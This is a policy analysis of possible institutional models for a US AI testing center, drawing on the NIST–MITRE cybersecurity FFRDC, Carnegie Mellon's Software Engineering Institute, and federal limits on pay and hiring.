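NIST buys each piece of work through a task order. NIST describes the work, negotiates the cost and terms with MITRE, and signs the order. Because companies competed for the whole contract in 2014, NIST can place further orders without a new competition if the work is within the contract's scope.

Other federal agencies, state and local governments, and nonprofits can also use the center, but they have to go through NIST. MITRE's *Work for Others* describes the procedure. The customer submits a form explaining what it needs, and the NCCoE's program office and NIST's contracting staff check that the request is feasible and fits both the contract and the center's mission. A customer whose request fails can revise and resubmit it.

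If NIST approves the request, the two agencies prepare an agreement, with a statement of work, a cost estimate and market research. NIST then asks MITRE for a proposal, the customer agency reviews it, and NIST awards the task order. SamSearch's *FAR 35.017-3* (2026) explains that NIST, as sponsor, remains responsible for keeping the work within the center's purpose.

NCCoE's *Collaborate with Us* lists among its past customers the Department of Homeland Security, which wanted a dashboard of cybersecurity risks across civilian agencies, and the Coast Guard, which wanted voluntary security guidelines for companies that move bulk liquids by sea. An AI testing center could serve several agencies in the same way. But the procedure looks slow for an urgent test, because two agencies and a contractor must all agree before work starts. A center that expected urgent requests would need a standing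 order funded in advance.

### From a shared problem to a practice guide

A typical NCCoE project begins with a problem that many organizations have. Staff talk to people in an industry, such as health care or energy, and pick a concern common to that industry. They also work with small groups of technology vendors on problems that affect several industries.

NIST then publishes a call for participation in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. Vendors that want to contribute must sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and a company work together and share resources. The NCCoE's core partners provide hardware, software and expertise, and send guest researchers who work at the center or remotely.

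The engineers combine the vendors' products into an example solution, and NIST publishes a practice guide in its Special Publication 1800 series that explains how to build it. Companies can copy the design, and the NCCoE asks them to report how well it works.

Everyone involved wants the project to succeed, because the vendors' products appear in a government guide, their customers get a design they can copy, and NIST gets wider use of secure technology. NIST can publish a good guide without naming any product that failed.

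### Renewal and oversight

NIST has kept MITRE as operator throughout. MITRE (2024) announced in October that NIST had renewed the contract for five years, through 2029, after the comprehensive review that federal rules require. A MITRE vice president said the review confirmed both the need for the center and the choice of MITRE. MITRE has an interest in saying so, but NIST did renew the contract, and two more options could extend it to 2039.

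NIST's record with another cybersecurity contractor is worse. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of software flaws, and relies on contractors to add details such as each flaw's severity. The contract for that work lapsed in February 2024. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that NIST had two years' notice that it needed a new contractor and still didn't have one ready, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*.

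That failure had nothing to do with the FFRDC, but it suggests that NIST could struggle to manage a much larger contractor for AI testing, especially one that held most of the expertise. A gap of a few months would also do more damage in AI testing, because developers might release new models in the meantime.

### AI work already under the contract

In December 2025 NIST announced $20 million for two AI centers that MITRE would run. One develops AI agents for manufacturing, and the other, agents that defend critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water plants, from cyberattacks. MITRE (2025) said the work builds on its role at the National Cybersecurity FFRDC.

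At least part of the money went through the FFRDC's contract. HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010-1333ND25FNB770170* (2025) shows a one-year task order of $9,885,000 for the infrastructure center, starting October 30, 2025. That order nearly equals the $10 million maximum Congress earmarked for CAISI in fiscal 2026. So NIST can already spend a substantial sum on AI work at a contractor without founding a new organization.

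The two centers mostly build and promote AI tools. By August 2026 NIST was describing their projects as two-year sprints, one of which aims to increase drone production tenfold. The original announcement said the centers would develop "technology evaluations" to reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI, but it left evaluations of American and foreign systems, and voluntary testing of frontier models, with CAISI.

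### What an AI testing center could copy

An AI center could easily use the same kind of contract. A sponsor could set a high spending ceiling, start with a few small orders and add more as it learned what worked. This would suit the prototype version of the National AI Laboratory. However, a high ceiling doesn't guarantee any money, and 95% of the ceiling on the NIST contract is unused.

The arrangement between NIST and MITRE, in which federal staff set the agenda and a contractor does much of the work, would also suit an AI center. The federal staff would presumably come from NIST's testing office. They would need to understand the tests well enough to spot a bad one, which is harder than checking that a set of security products works together.

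An AI center could use the same kind of agreements with companies, but the companies' incentives would differ. A Cooperative Research and Development Agreement could set out what a developer will share and how the center will protect it, and CAISI has already signed voluntary agreements with several developers. A vendor that joins an NCCoE project can expect good publicity, while a developer that submits a model for testing may get unfavorable results. If the developer disliked the results, it could refuse to submit its next model. A center with no legal power over developers would then have to choose between softening its reports and losing access.

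The NCCoE has little experience of that conflict, since its projects are meant to produce designs that work. Testers of a frontier model look for ways to make it fail or do harm, and may have to tell its developer that it isn't ready for release. Other parts of MITRE have relevant skills. MITRE's public tools include ATT&CK, a catalog of hackers' methods, and CALDERA, which imitates attackers. But the NCCoE can't supply a tested procedure for handling a developer that disputes the findings.

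The center's arrangements for computing and pay also suit AI evaluation poorly. MITRE is relying on its own AI laboratory and a computing facility called the Federal AI Sandbox for its AI centers. If NIST later replaced MITRE, it might lose access to both. And $190,000 per worker, including overhead, would not be enough to hire many people whom AI companies also want.

### Adding AI testing to the existing center

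NIST could probably order some AI testing from MITRE now, without amending anything. The 2014 request for proposals, reproduced in HigherGov's *NIST/NCCoE Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2014), covers practical cybersecurity solutions as well as research and engineering for "trustworthy information systems". Testing whether attackers can hijack an AI agent fits that description well. Testing whether a model can break into a network fits a little less closely but still concerns cybersecurity.

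NIST would have to change the center's mission before the center could evaluate AI models for biological weapons risks or deceptive behavior. MITRE's *National Cybersecurity FFRDC* gives the current mission as one that "accelerates secure technologies across industry and government". Only a very generous reading of that would include testing whether a model can help someone grow a virus.

Federal rules treat such a change much like the creation of a new center. Under *35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, the sponsor must again establish the need and the government's ability to judge the work, publish the required notices, and notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Department of Energy's *RFO Part 35 Model Text* (2025) shows that the rewritten regulation still covers establishing and changing a center in one section. Commerce's own rule, *1335.017-2 Establishing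 or changing an FFRDC*, also requires a designated official to approve the change.

These rules exist partly because FFRDCs tend to spread into new fields and take on new customers, a problem known as mission creep. Gallo describes several attempts to contain it. The Energy Department requires an in-depth review when outside work at some of its laboratories passes a set level, and Congress caps staff-years at defense centers partly for the same reason. The Government Accountability Office expects sponsors to check each center's annual research plan against its mission. The rules don't forbid a wider mission for MITRE's center, but Commerce would have to put the new mission in writing and justify it, rather than just let AI orders accumulate.

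Another difficulty is that NIST chose MITRE in 2014 to run a cybersecurity center, so a university with a strong AI department may have seen no reason to bid. Federal law lets an agency skip competition to establish or maintain an essential research capability at an FFRDC. If Commerce used that exemption, it would save most of the 17 months that NIST took to found the original center but give up the chance to find an operator better suited to AI.

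The Federation of American Scientists wants clear boundaries between its proposed laboratory and the cybersecurity center. Supporters of a new laboratory have a stake in where Commerce sets those boundaries, because the more model testing NIST gives to MITRE, the harder it is to argue that no existing source can do that work.

A task order limited to cyber evaluations would be the cheapest way to test how well the arrangement works. NIST's own AI testers could compare MITRE's results with theirs before Commerce decided whether to widen the existing center's mission or create a separate center. If the order went badly, NIST could let it expire.

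## The Software Engineering Institute as a center built for a new technical field

MITRE's center at NIST helps businesses use security products that already exist. An AI testing center would have to invent many of its methods, so it would have more in common with the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the FFRDC that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Department of Defense. When the department founded SEI in 1984, people still disagreed about whether writing software counted as engineering.

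*A Technical History of the SEI* (Druffel, 2017) is the most detailed account of the institute. Larry Druffel directed the SEI from 1986 to 1996 and SEI staff wrote the history, so its claims of success call for some caution.

### Why the Defense Department wanted a new center

By the early 1980s, software problems often caused weapons and command systems to arrive late or fail. Programmers wrote much of the software in low-level languages, some used by only one military service. Managers commonly chose a system's hardware before anyone had thought about its software. Few universities taught software engineering, and the field had no accepted set of practices.

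The department was also developing a common programming language, Ada, and had too few specialists for the work. Existing FFRDCs employed some software experts but concentrated on areas such as space, radar and logistics. DARPA, the department's research agency, recruited distinguished outside reviewers to help with Ada. The military services had less influence among computer scientists and couldn't easily do the same.

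In 1982 a task force of defense software specialists proposed a large research program that included a new institute. The program was popular, but resistance to a new FFRDC threatened to delay all of it. A senior official therefore let the program go ahead and asked a separate panel of industry and university leaders to consider the institute. The panel strongly endorsed it in 1983.

The department invited bids in May 1984. Seven universities or consortia competed, some backed by heavy lobbying from their regions, and Carnegie Mellon won in December. The first contract was worth $100 million over five years, or $20 million a year, which is roughly $60 million a year at today's prices.

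The planners wanted SEI to spend 60% of its core budget on "technology transition", which meant turning research into methods and tools that working engineers could use. Another 20% would go to direct help for defense programs, and research and education would get 10% each. The planners assumed that good ideas already existed and that the hard part was getting people to adopt them. An AI testing center could not assume that, so it would probably need to spend far more than 10% on research.

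SEI struggled in its first year. It started with 15 staff, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Government, CMU and SEI Leaders Celebrate 40 Years of Advancing Software*, and worked in an old factory while its building was under construction. Robert Kent, its first program manager at the Air Force, recalls in Druffel's history that competing pressures from the department, universities and industry led to the replacement of two directors, which stalled the institute's work. A new AI center could easily have the same trouble, since the government, academic researchers and AI companies would all want different things from it.

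The institute helped build the field. It designed a model master's degree in software engineering and, because few professors could teach the subject, sent other universities videotapes of Carnegie Mellon's lectures. Professional bodies endorsed the curriculum. By August 2014, SEI had also hosted 292 "resident affiliates", software professionals from government and industry who worked there for up to 18 months and then took what they learned back to their employers. Druffel concedes that software engineering would have become an academic discipline without the videotapes but argues that SEI sped this up.

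### What the Capability Maturity Model rated

SEI's best-known product, the Capability Maturity Model, began in 1986, when the Air Force and MITRE asked for a way to judge whether a software contractor was likely to perform well. SEI had just recruited Watts Humphrey, who had led similar work at IBM. SEI held workshops with experts from government, industry and universities to agree on which practices led to better results, and published a questionnaire and an assessment method in 1987. These grew into the model, which sorts organizations into five levels.

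| Level | Name | What the organization does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Works without a stable process, so success depends on individuals |
| 2 | Repeatable | Tracks cost, schedule and functions well enough to repeat earlier successes |
| 3 | Defined | Uses a documented, standard process across its projects |
| 4 | Managed | Measures its process and the quality of its products in detail |
| 5 | Optimizing | Uses those measurements to keep improving the process |

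To reach a level, an organization had to satisfy a set of "key process areas", such as project planning or quality assurance. The model therefore rated how an organization worked, and assessors did not test its software. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) stated the premise behind this approach in a 1999 audit of the Customs Service, writing that the quality of software depends largely on the quality of the process used to produce it.

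At first SEI assessed contractors in confidence, to help them improve. Then the Air Force asked for a method that government buyers could use to assess them. Druffel calls this a "serious dilemma", because SEI had promised to protect what companies told it. SEI created a separate method, the Software Capability Evaluation, and trained government staff to carry it out. The two methods sometimes gave inconsistent results, so SEI later published a common standard for both.

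An AI center could face the same request. A developer will probably be more open about a model's weaknesses with a research partner than with an examiner who reports to its customers or regulators. Giving the two jobs to different people, as SEI did, would help, but developers would still have to trust those people not to share information with each other.

### How the government used the ratings

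In a typical competition, trained evaluators compared each bidder's practices with the model, and the officials choosing the winner used the findings to judge how risky each bid was. Different defense agencies evaluated the same companies so often that the department looked for ways to reuse earlier results, according to *Reuse of Software Capability Evaluations in Source Selection*.

Federal agencies also came to use the ratings to screen contractors. Route Fifty's *HUD concurs with GAO criticism of software acquisitions* (2001) reported that many agencies would not let a company bid on software work unless it had reached at least Level 3. In Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims* (2002), a defense official said that managers of major software programs had to choose contractors with mature processes, using criteria equivalent to Level 3.

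GAO also applied the model, which SEI had built for defense contractors, to the government's own programmers. GAO's *Software Capability Evaluation* found that two software units at a civilian agency, the Department of Veterans Affairs, satisfied none of the process areas needed for Level 2. It recommended that the department put off major software investments until the units reached Level 2.

### Whether higher ratings meant better software

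The evidence that the model improved software is suggestive but indirect. Army, Air Force and other military units whose improvement programs resembled SEI's recommended approach themselves reported better quality and productivity, according to Government Executive's *GAO tells Pentagon to share software best practices* (2001). Druffel cites productivity gains of 25% or more and cuts of up to 80% in testing costs and schedules, but those come from the Team Software Process, a later SEI method for training development teams. Neither finding compares the finished software of highly rated and lower-rated companies. Even Druffel claims only that organizations became more consistent and "presumably" produced better software.

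Military software as a whole continued to have serious problems. GAO's *Mission-Critical Systems* (1992) described persistent problems with cost, schedule and performance eight years after SEI's founding. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) estimated that the Defense Department might have spent as much as $8 billion in fiscal 2003 reworking software because of quality problems. In 2009 GAO found that the department did not know what effect its process improvement efforts were having.

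This doesn't show that the model failed, because the department was also taking on much more software work. Defense spending on mission-critical software rose from about $9 billion in 1985 to $30 billion in 1990, according to GAO's *Importance and Prevalence of Embedded Computer Systems*. Software might have been worse without SEI. But the department made the ratings a condition of winning contracts without collecting the data that could have shown whether the model worked.

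### When the rating became the goal

Once contracts depended on ratings, companies had a reason to pursue the rating itself. Nextgov's *Integrators aim high on software methodology* (1999) described contractors announcing that they had reached the "coveted" Level 5 and noted that not every company published its results. Buyers were therefore more likely to hear about good ratings than bad ones.

Even an accurate rating could mislead a buyer. In *Maintain control*, an editorial for government technology managers, Temin (2002) advised readers to ask vendors when they had earned their rating and whether the developers responsible for it were still at the company and would work on the buyer's project. The Air Force eventually worked with SEI on short reviews to check whether contractors were following the processes described in their proposals. Officials would not have needed these reviews if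 they could have relied on the ratings.

SEI licensed outside assessors, and by 2013 there were 500 certified lead appraisers. Organizations in 74 countries have used the model's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration. Licensing spread the method far more widely than SEI's own staff could have, but it also created a profession whose income depended on demand for ratings.

An AI benchmark that decided which models the government could buy or developers could release would create similar incentives, and it might be easier to game. SEI published its criteria so that contractors could prepare, which made sense because preparing meant adopting better practices. But a developer that prepares for a published AI test may only teach its model the answers. An AI center would need to keep some tests secret, replace them often and check that customers receive the same model it tested.

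### The response team after the Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, onto the early internet. It disabled about a tenth of the network's 88,000 machines. Security experts mostly used the same network to communicate, so the worm also cut off many of the people trying to stop it from one another.

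The following week, DARPA asked SEI to create a permanent team to coordinate responses to such attacks. The team, now called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), began work on December 6, 34 days after the worm. It had one SEI staff member, an administrative assistant and three part-timers borrowed from the IT department. The first emergency call came within hours of DARPA's public announcement, and the team issued its first security advisory before the end of the year.

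SEI could move this fast because DARPA already oversaw its technical work and Carnegie Mellon already had a contract and staff. An existing center could probably add a small AI emergency team just as quickly, but SEI's speed is little evidence of how long a new center would take.

CERT/CC's founders wanted a neutral broker outside government with no regulatory power. It soon had to deal with software companies that preferred to keep flaws quiet, since the major vendors published little about them in the 1990s. The procedure it developed works as follows:

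1. Someone who finds a flaw reports it to CERT/CC through a secure channel.
2. CERT/CC tells the vendor, without naming the finder if the finder wants to stay anonymous. If several competitors' products have the same flaw, it works with all of them.
3. The vendor has 45 days to fix the flaw before CERT/CC makes it public, and can ask for longer if the repair is complicated.
4. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, CERT/CC discloses it.

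By 2012 CERT/CC had working relationships with more than 600 vendors, even though it published their mistakes. Druffel also credits it with helping to persuade vendors to give away security updates they had planned to sell. The team still does this work. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), published in November, describes a flaw in several companies' products and reports that multiple vendors have issued fixes.

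CERT/CC is good evidence that a center with no legal powers can publish bad news about companies and keep their trust. But it learned of flaws from outside researchers, so a vendor that refused to cooperate mainly lost the chance to prepare a fix before the flaw was made public. Testers of unreleased AI models need the developer to give them access, so a developer that refuses to cooperate can prevent the test.

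CERT/CC's approach would work better for models already on the market, which outside researchers can also examine. Even then, a 45-day deadline might not suit AI. A software company can usually fix a bug, but an AI developer may have no reliable way to remove a dangerous capability from a model. Publishing the details could then help attackers without protecting users.

### SEI's present AI work

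SEI has extended its incident response work to AI. In November 2023 it formed the Artificial Intelligence Security Incident Response Team, which analyzes and responds to attacks on AI systems and studies their vulnerabilities, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that SEI researchers had seen an urgent need for such a team that summer. SEI also lists among its publications a paper its staff wrote with OpenAI researchers on the opportunities and risks of using large language models in cybersecurity.

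SEI's newest AI measure rates organizations, as its original maturity model did. In June 2026, SEI and the consulting firm Accenture released a maturity model for companies adopting AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The developers reviewed more than 100 earlier efforts, surveyed nearly 600 practitioners and ran trials at large companies, ExecutiveBiz reports. Accenture sells AI projects, so it stands to gain if companies use the model to plan their spending. The CMMI Institute has launched a competing AI maturity model, according to the professional association ISACA, but neither model tests whether an AI system is dangerous.

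Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*, which marked the renewal of SEI's contract in June 2025, lists the incident team, a national initiative on engineering AI for defense, and work to establish "AI engineering" as a discipline. It doesn't mention a program for evaluating frontier models.

Carnegie Mellon said in September 2025 that SEI had "more than 600" staff, close to the Federation of American Scientists' figure of 700. SEI's contract figures are much larger than the $130 million annual budget the Federation reports. The 2025 renewal is worth $1.5 billion over five years, and the Defense Department awarded it without competition, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence*. The previous contract allowed up to $2.7 billion, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Contract Renewed by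 Department of Defense*. Both figures are probably ceilings well above SEI's actual spending, as with MITRE's contract at NIST.

### How the sponsor changed the work

Technical oversight of SEI moved from the Air Force to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1987, to DARPA in 1988 and back to the Secretary's office in 1998. Druffel writes that each move brought changes in strategy.

The way SEI was funded also changed what it did. Some military program offices saw the 20% of core funding for direct support as a source of free help, so the Air Force encouraged SEI to charge them instead. Demand grew until this paid work dominated SEI's activities, and the planned division of effort became impractical. In 2010 the department told SEI to use its core funding mainly for research and rewrote the mission statement to match.

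An AI center that relied on paid orders could drift in the same way. Agencies would pay to test the products they wanted to buy, but might not pay for research into whether the tests were any good. A sponsor could guard against this by setting aside core funding for research from the start.

SEI could do some frontier testing, and the Federation has named it as a possible assessor of models' hacking abilities. Its managers have long encouraged it to take paid work from other agencies, so Commerce might be able to buy tests there. That would be simpler than founding a center, and Congress has long barred the Defense Department from using its annual appropriations to create new FFRDCs of its own. But the Defense Department approves SEI's work and would presumably put its own needs first, so Commerce could have to wait for staff just as a new model was about to come out.

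## Pay and hiring

The usual case for a center starts with pay. Evaluating frontier models takes researchers whom AI companies also want, and federal pay rules keep the government from matching the companies' offers. Those rules don't apply to an FFRDC's staff, who work for a contractor, so a center could legally pay more than CAISI and hire faster. Whether it would pay more depends on its budget, and the existing FFRDCs that most resemble an AI testing center don't seem to pay especially well.

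### Who can do the work

Most people who could test frontier models work outside government, according to LawAI, a legal research organization that studied how the government could call up AI security experts in a crisis. Frontier companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, while CAISI and similar federal teams are small and overstretched.

LawAI also points to potential recruits outside companies, at universities, existing FFRDCs and nonprofits such as METR, which builds tests of whether AI systems pose real safety risks. People at nonprofits expect lower pay on average, and doctoral students don't yet hold company stock. A government tester that could offer $250,000 would probably have a good chance of hiring many of these people, even if it couldn't hire a company's star researchers.

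Citizenship rules also shrink the pool of candidates. CAISSI requires its employees to be US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, but noncitizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American institutions awarded in 2022. A center could hire some of them for unclassified work, as national laboratories already do, though few could get a security clearance. Being able to hire noncitizens may be as useful to a center as its freedom over pay.

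### What the civil service can pay

Most federal employees are on the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades with ten steps each. Their salaries can't exceed Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate scale for senior officials. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, lists Level IV at $197,200 for 2026 in its *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*.

The cap limits pay even outside the most expensive cities. NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* lists $197,200 for each of the top three steps of the highest grade in the Dallas area. NIST uses broad pay bands instead of grades, but the 2026 chart in its *Alternative Personnel Management System* includes the same $197,200 figure.

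| Pay arrangement | Most it can pay in 2026 |
|---|---|
| General Schedule salary | $197,200 |
| Senior scientific or professional post | $228,000, or $209,600 if OPM has not certified the agency's appraisal system |
| General Schedule salary plus bonuses | $253,100 |
| Temporary expert or consultant at NIST | $164,301 a year, or $629.84 a day |

The Federation of American Scientists suggests using the senior scientific pay scale (OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST*) for its enlarged institute, CAISI+. The most that scale allows is about $31,000 more than an ordinary employee can earn.

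Agencies can also pay annual bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% if OPM agrees, according to Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief from the America First Policy Institute. A researcher at the salary cap who got a 25% bonus would earn $246,500. A 50% bonus would take the total past $253,100, the top rate on the Executive Schedule, and the agency could not pay the excess that year. For a few exceptional hires, OPM can also grant "critical position pay", which can go above that ceiling.

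CAISSI's own offers have stayed within the ordinary scale. In December 2025 it advertised for an AI research scientist in Washington or San Francisco at $120,579 to $195,200, and the upper figure was that year's cap. Applicants had to use the federal jobs website, and NIST would read only the first two pages of a résumé, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. That limit is poorly suited to choosing a scientist with a long list of publications.

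### What AI companies pay

The Federation of American Scientists wrote in its proposal for a National AI Laboratory that new PhDs joining AI companies often earn twice the federal cap and that senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. Twice the 2026 cap is about $394,000, and five times is about $986,000.

The lower figure, $394,000 for a new PhD, is plausible. Salvador and colleagues report that the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000, citing Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their pay. They link to the site's page for one company, Anthropic, so the figure may not hold across the industry. But if a typical engineer at a leading company earns that much, $394,000 would not be unusual for a new PhD.

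The evidence for the higher figure is weaker. LawAI reports that top frontier researchers can earn seven or eight figures, and Salvador and colleagues mention a reported Meta offer of $1.5 billion. These examples show that some researchers earn far more than five times the cap, but not that most senior researchers do. An evaluation center would also need many people who aren't famous enough to attract such offers.

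The Federation compares total compensation in industry, which often includes stock, with a federal limit on salary alone. Its industry figures are about 1.6 and 3.9 times the $253,100 federal limit on salary and bonuses together. That gap is still too wide for any realistic bonus policy to close.

### Ways around ordinary federal hiring

CAISSI can fill some posts through several routes that are faster than the competitive process used for most federal jobs. Each route limits whom CAISSI can hire, what it can pay or what the person can do.

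| Route | Who is eligible | Pay | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Applicants for technical AI posts | Normal federal scale | Speeds up selection only; OPM has authorized it for AI roles through 2028 |
| Schedule A appointment, part of the "excepted service" | Depends on the type; most allow company staff | General Schedule | "Critical need" posts last 30 days, renewable once; professors can work 130 days a year; exchange programs can last four years |
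| Expert or consultant | Anyone, including company staff | Up to $164,301, or unpaid | Cannot do regular employees' work or cover staff shortages |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) exchange | Staff of universities, FFRDCs and other nonprofits | Negotiable; the home employer can keep paying | Two years, renewable once; for-profit companies cannot take part |

LawAI finds that these routes routinely take three to six months, and an IPA exchange can take a year. Direct hire helps an agency choose among applicants, but Salvador and colleagues observe that attracting good applicants is harder.

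An advantage of the expert route is that it is open to people at AI companies, who can keep their company salaries if they serve unpaid. But testing models is CAISSI's regular work, so an expert who joined an evaluation team might break the rule against doing employees' jobs. Paid experts also earn less than permanent staff, because NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* bases their pay on the national salary table, without the extra that employees get in expensive areas.

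IPA exchanges offer the best way around the pay cap. The law lets the agency and the home institution split the cost however they like, and a philanthropic foundation can reimburse the home institution. A researcher from METR or a university could therefore spend two years at CAISSI without taking a pay cut. The researcher must have worked for the home institution for at least 90 days. They can lead a project but not supervise federal employees. The home institution can end the exchange at any time, which makes it hard to rely on borrowed staff for long-term work.

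FFRDCs can lend staff under the same law, so CAISSI could borrow evaluators from MITRE or RAND without Commerce creating a new center. If Commerce did create one, its researchers could spend part of their careers at CAISSI while keeping their contractor salaries, which would help CAISSI keep the expertise it needs to supervise the center.

Congress is considering wider hiring powers. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill, would let NIST keep hiring "critical technical experts" through 2035 (Congress.wiki, 2026). A bipartisan group has proposed an AI Talent Act to modernize the hiring of technical staff, FedScoop reports. Salvador and colleagues propose letting each agency hire up to 20 AI specialists through a program modeled on one at the Pentagon, which can pay outside experts more than the usual scale. Twenty such hires would make a big difference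 to an office as small as CAISSI.

None of these routes would help much now, because CAISSI isn't recruiting. On September 30, 2026, its careers page listed all six teams, including those for cyber, chemical and biological testing, as "not hiring at this time".

### What FFRDCs can pay, and what they do pay

A contractor can pay its staff as much as it likes, but federal law limits how much of any one person's pay it can charge to the government. The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 set the limit at $487,000 a year, including bonuses, and tied it to an index of labor costs. By 2025 the limit had risen to about $670,000. Agency heads can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills the government needs.

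A center could therefore match the $500,000 median at a leading AI company and charge all of it to its sponsor. It ordinarily could not charge the sponsor the full salary of a senior researcher who earns five times the federal cap. The operator would have to cover over $300,000 a year of that salary from its own funds or from donations, and donations from AI companies or their investors would defeat the purpose of an independent center.

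Existing centers spend far less than the law allows. Spending, including overhead, is estimated at about $186,000 per employee at the Software Engineering Institute and $190,000 per worker on MITRE's AI order at NIST. If overhead added 80% to salaries, which is only an assumption, average pay would be around $105,000 in both cases.

Averages like these include administrators and junior engineers, and the best researchers surely earn much more. Still, they suggest that exemption from the federal pay scale isn't enough to bring salaries up to AI company levels. The sponsor has to pay the salaries from its own appropriation. An official who approved $500,000 salaries for a contractor's staff while the federal employees supervising them earned less than $200,000 would probably have to explain it to Congress.

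### The cost of 50 researchers

Suppose the government wants 50 experienced evaluators, and that benefits, offices and administration add 50% to their pay at CAISSI, while the contractor's overhead and fee add 80% at a center. Both rates are assumptions, and actual rates vary widely between contractors. Computing would cost extra in every case.

| Where they work and what they earn | Pay per researcher | Total pay | Total with overhead |
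|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, at the 2026 salary cap | $197,200 | $9.9 million | $14.8 million |
| Center, at the same salary | $197,200 | $9.9 million | $17.7 million |
| Center, at a moderate premium | $300,000 | $15.0 million | $27.0 million |
| Center, at the median for an AI company engineer | $500,000 | $25.0 million | $45.0 million |
| Center, at five times the federal cap | $986,000 | $49.3 million | $88.7 million |

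The table probably overstates the cost of high salaries, since a researcher who earns $500,000 doesn't need a bigger office than one who earns $200,000. If overhead stayed at the same dollar amount per person, matching the AI company median would cost about $33 million instead of $45 million.

Even at federal pay, 50 researchers would use nearly all of CAISSI's $10 million maximum earmark before overhead or computing. Congress could therefore expand CAISSI considerably before the pay cap became its main problem. The IFP plan for 184 staff inside government, at $84 million a year, comes to about $457,000 per person, though that covers much more than salaries.

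With $27 million, a sponsor could employ 50 researchers at a center for $300,000 each, or about 91 at CAISSI on the maximum salary. The center would be better value only if the extra $103,000 in salary per person attracted people who were much more productive or who would otherwise not come at all. That may well be true for the few researchers who design new kinds of tests, but it is less likely for the engineers who maintain testing software.

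### What draws researchers besides money

The Federation of American Scientists expects the freedom to publish, important scientific problems and a public mission to attract people to a center. It notes that many top industry researchers have looked for university jobs despite drastically lower salaries. Salvador and colleagues report that many AI researchers choose an employer for its mission, its ideology or its "startup" atmosphere. LawAI suggests that the chance to work directly on the newest models also draws people to companies. All three argue for new ways to bring talent into government, and they rely on general observations about the job market rather than surveys of evaluators.

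Some of these attractions, such as access to unreleased models, don't depend on legal form. CAISI has stopped making its research public, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so a researcher who wants a scientific reputation now has less reason to work there. A federally funded research center could promise its staff more freedom to publish, if its sponsor agreed.

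There is some evidence that technologists will work for federal pay. When OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025, offering one- or two-year government posts to about 1,000 people, over 35,000 expressed interest in the first month. But expressing interest takes little effort, and most of those people presumably can't design evaluations for frontier AI models.

### How Britain recruited inside government

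UK AISI is better evidence because it hired its technical staff, more than 100 people, into the civil service. In 2025 it advertised jobs for research scientists and engineers at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, depending on experience. Roughly half of that pay was a technical allowance on top of the ordinary civil service salary. At recent exchange rates, the top of the range was about the same as the American cap.

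The institute hired senior people who probably did not join for the money. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its chief scientist, and Jade Leung, also from OpenAI, became its chief technology officer.

Britain had some advantages that CAISSI lacks. AI companies generally pay less in London than in San Francisco, so the pay gap between government and industry was smaller. The institute also had generous funding from the start and strong support from the prime minister, so recruits could expect colleagues, computers and influence.

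Still, Britain attracted experienced researchers to work inside government by adding an allowance to the normal salary and giving the office a budget large enough to pay it. American law would make such an allowance harder to pay, but bonuses and critical position pay could partly substitute for it.

### Staff losses at CAISSI

CAISSI has also had trouble keeping people. In February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts targeted employees on probation, usually those in their first year of a federal job. The institute was especially exposed because it was little more than a year old, and researchers choosing between it and an AI company would have noticed the risk.

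The Associated Press reported more departures in November 2026, after the office had lost two directors in a year. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (The Daily Signal, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department replaced one of them, a former Anthropic researcher, almost immediately. Higher salaries alone would not have prevented these losses, and recruits may worry more about whether the office will still employ them in a year than about pay.

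The contractor would employ the center's staff, so they would be safer from a mass dismissal of federal employees, but budget cuts could still cost them their jobs. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, an FFRDC, laid off about 530 people in February 2024 when money for its Mars work became uncertain. A long contract with core funding would reassure recruits more than FFRDC status would.

### Company shares

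Shares can be a bigger obstacle than salary to hiring people who already work at AI companies. Federal criminal law bars government employees from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their finances. An evaluator who held shares in OpenAI could not help decide whether an OpenAI model was safe to release. The rule can also apply to evaluating a rival's model if the result would affect the value of those shares.

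LawAI explains that stock options and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date, can also create a conflict of interest as soon as an employee receives them, even before the shares vest. An employee may have to give up unvested shares to join the government, and a company that helped by letting them vest early might break a separate rule against outside pay for government work. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell.

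Part-time service solves only some of this. An agency can designate someone a "special government employee" if they will work no more than 130 days a year. That person can keep an outside salary but is still subject to the criminal rule on financial conflicts, as unpaid experts and people on IPA exchanges generally are.

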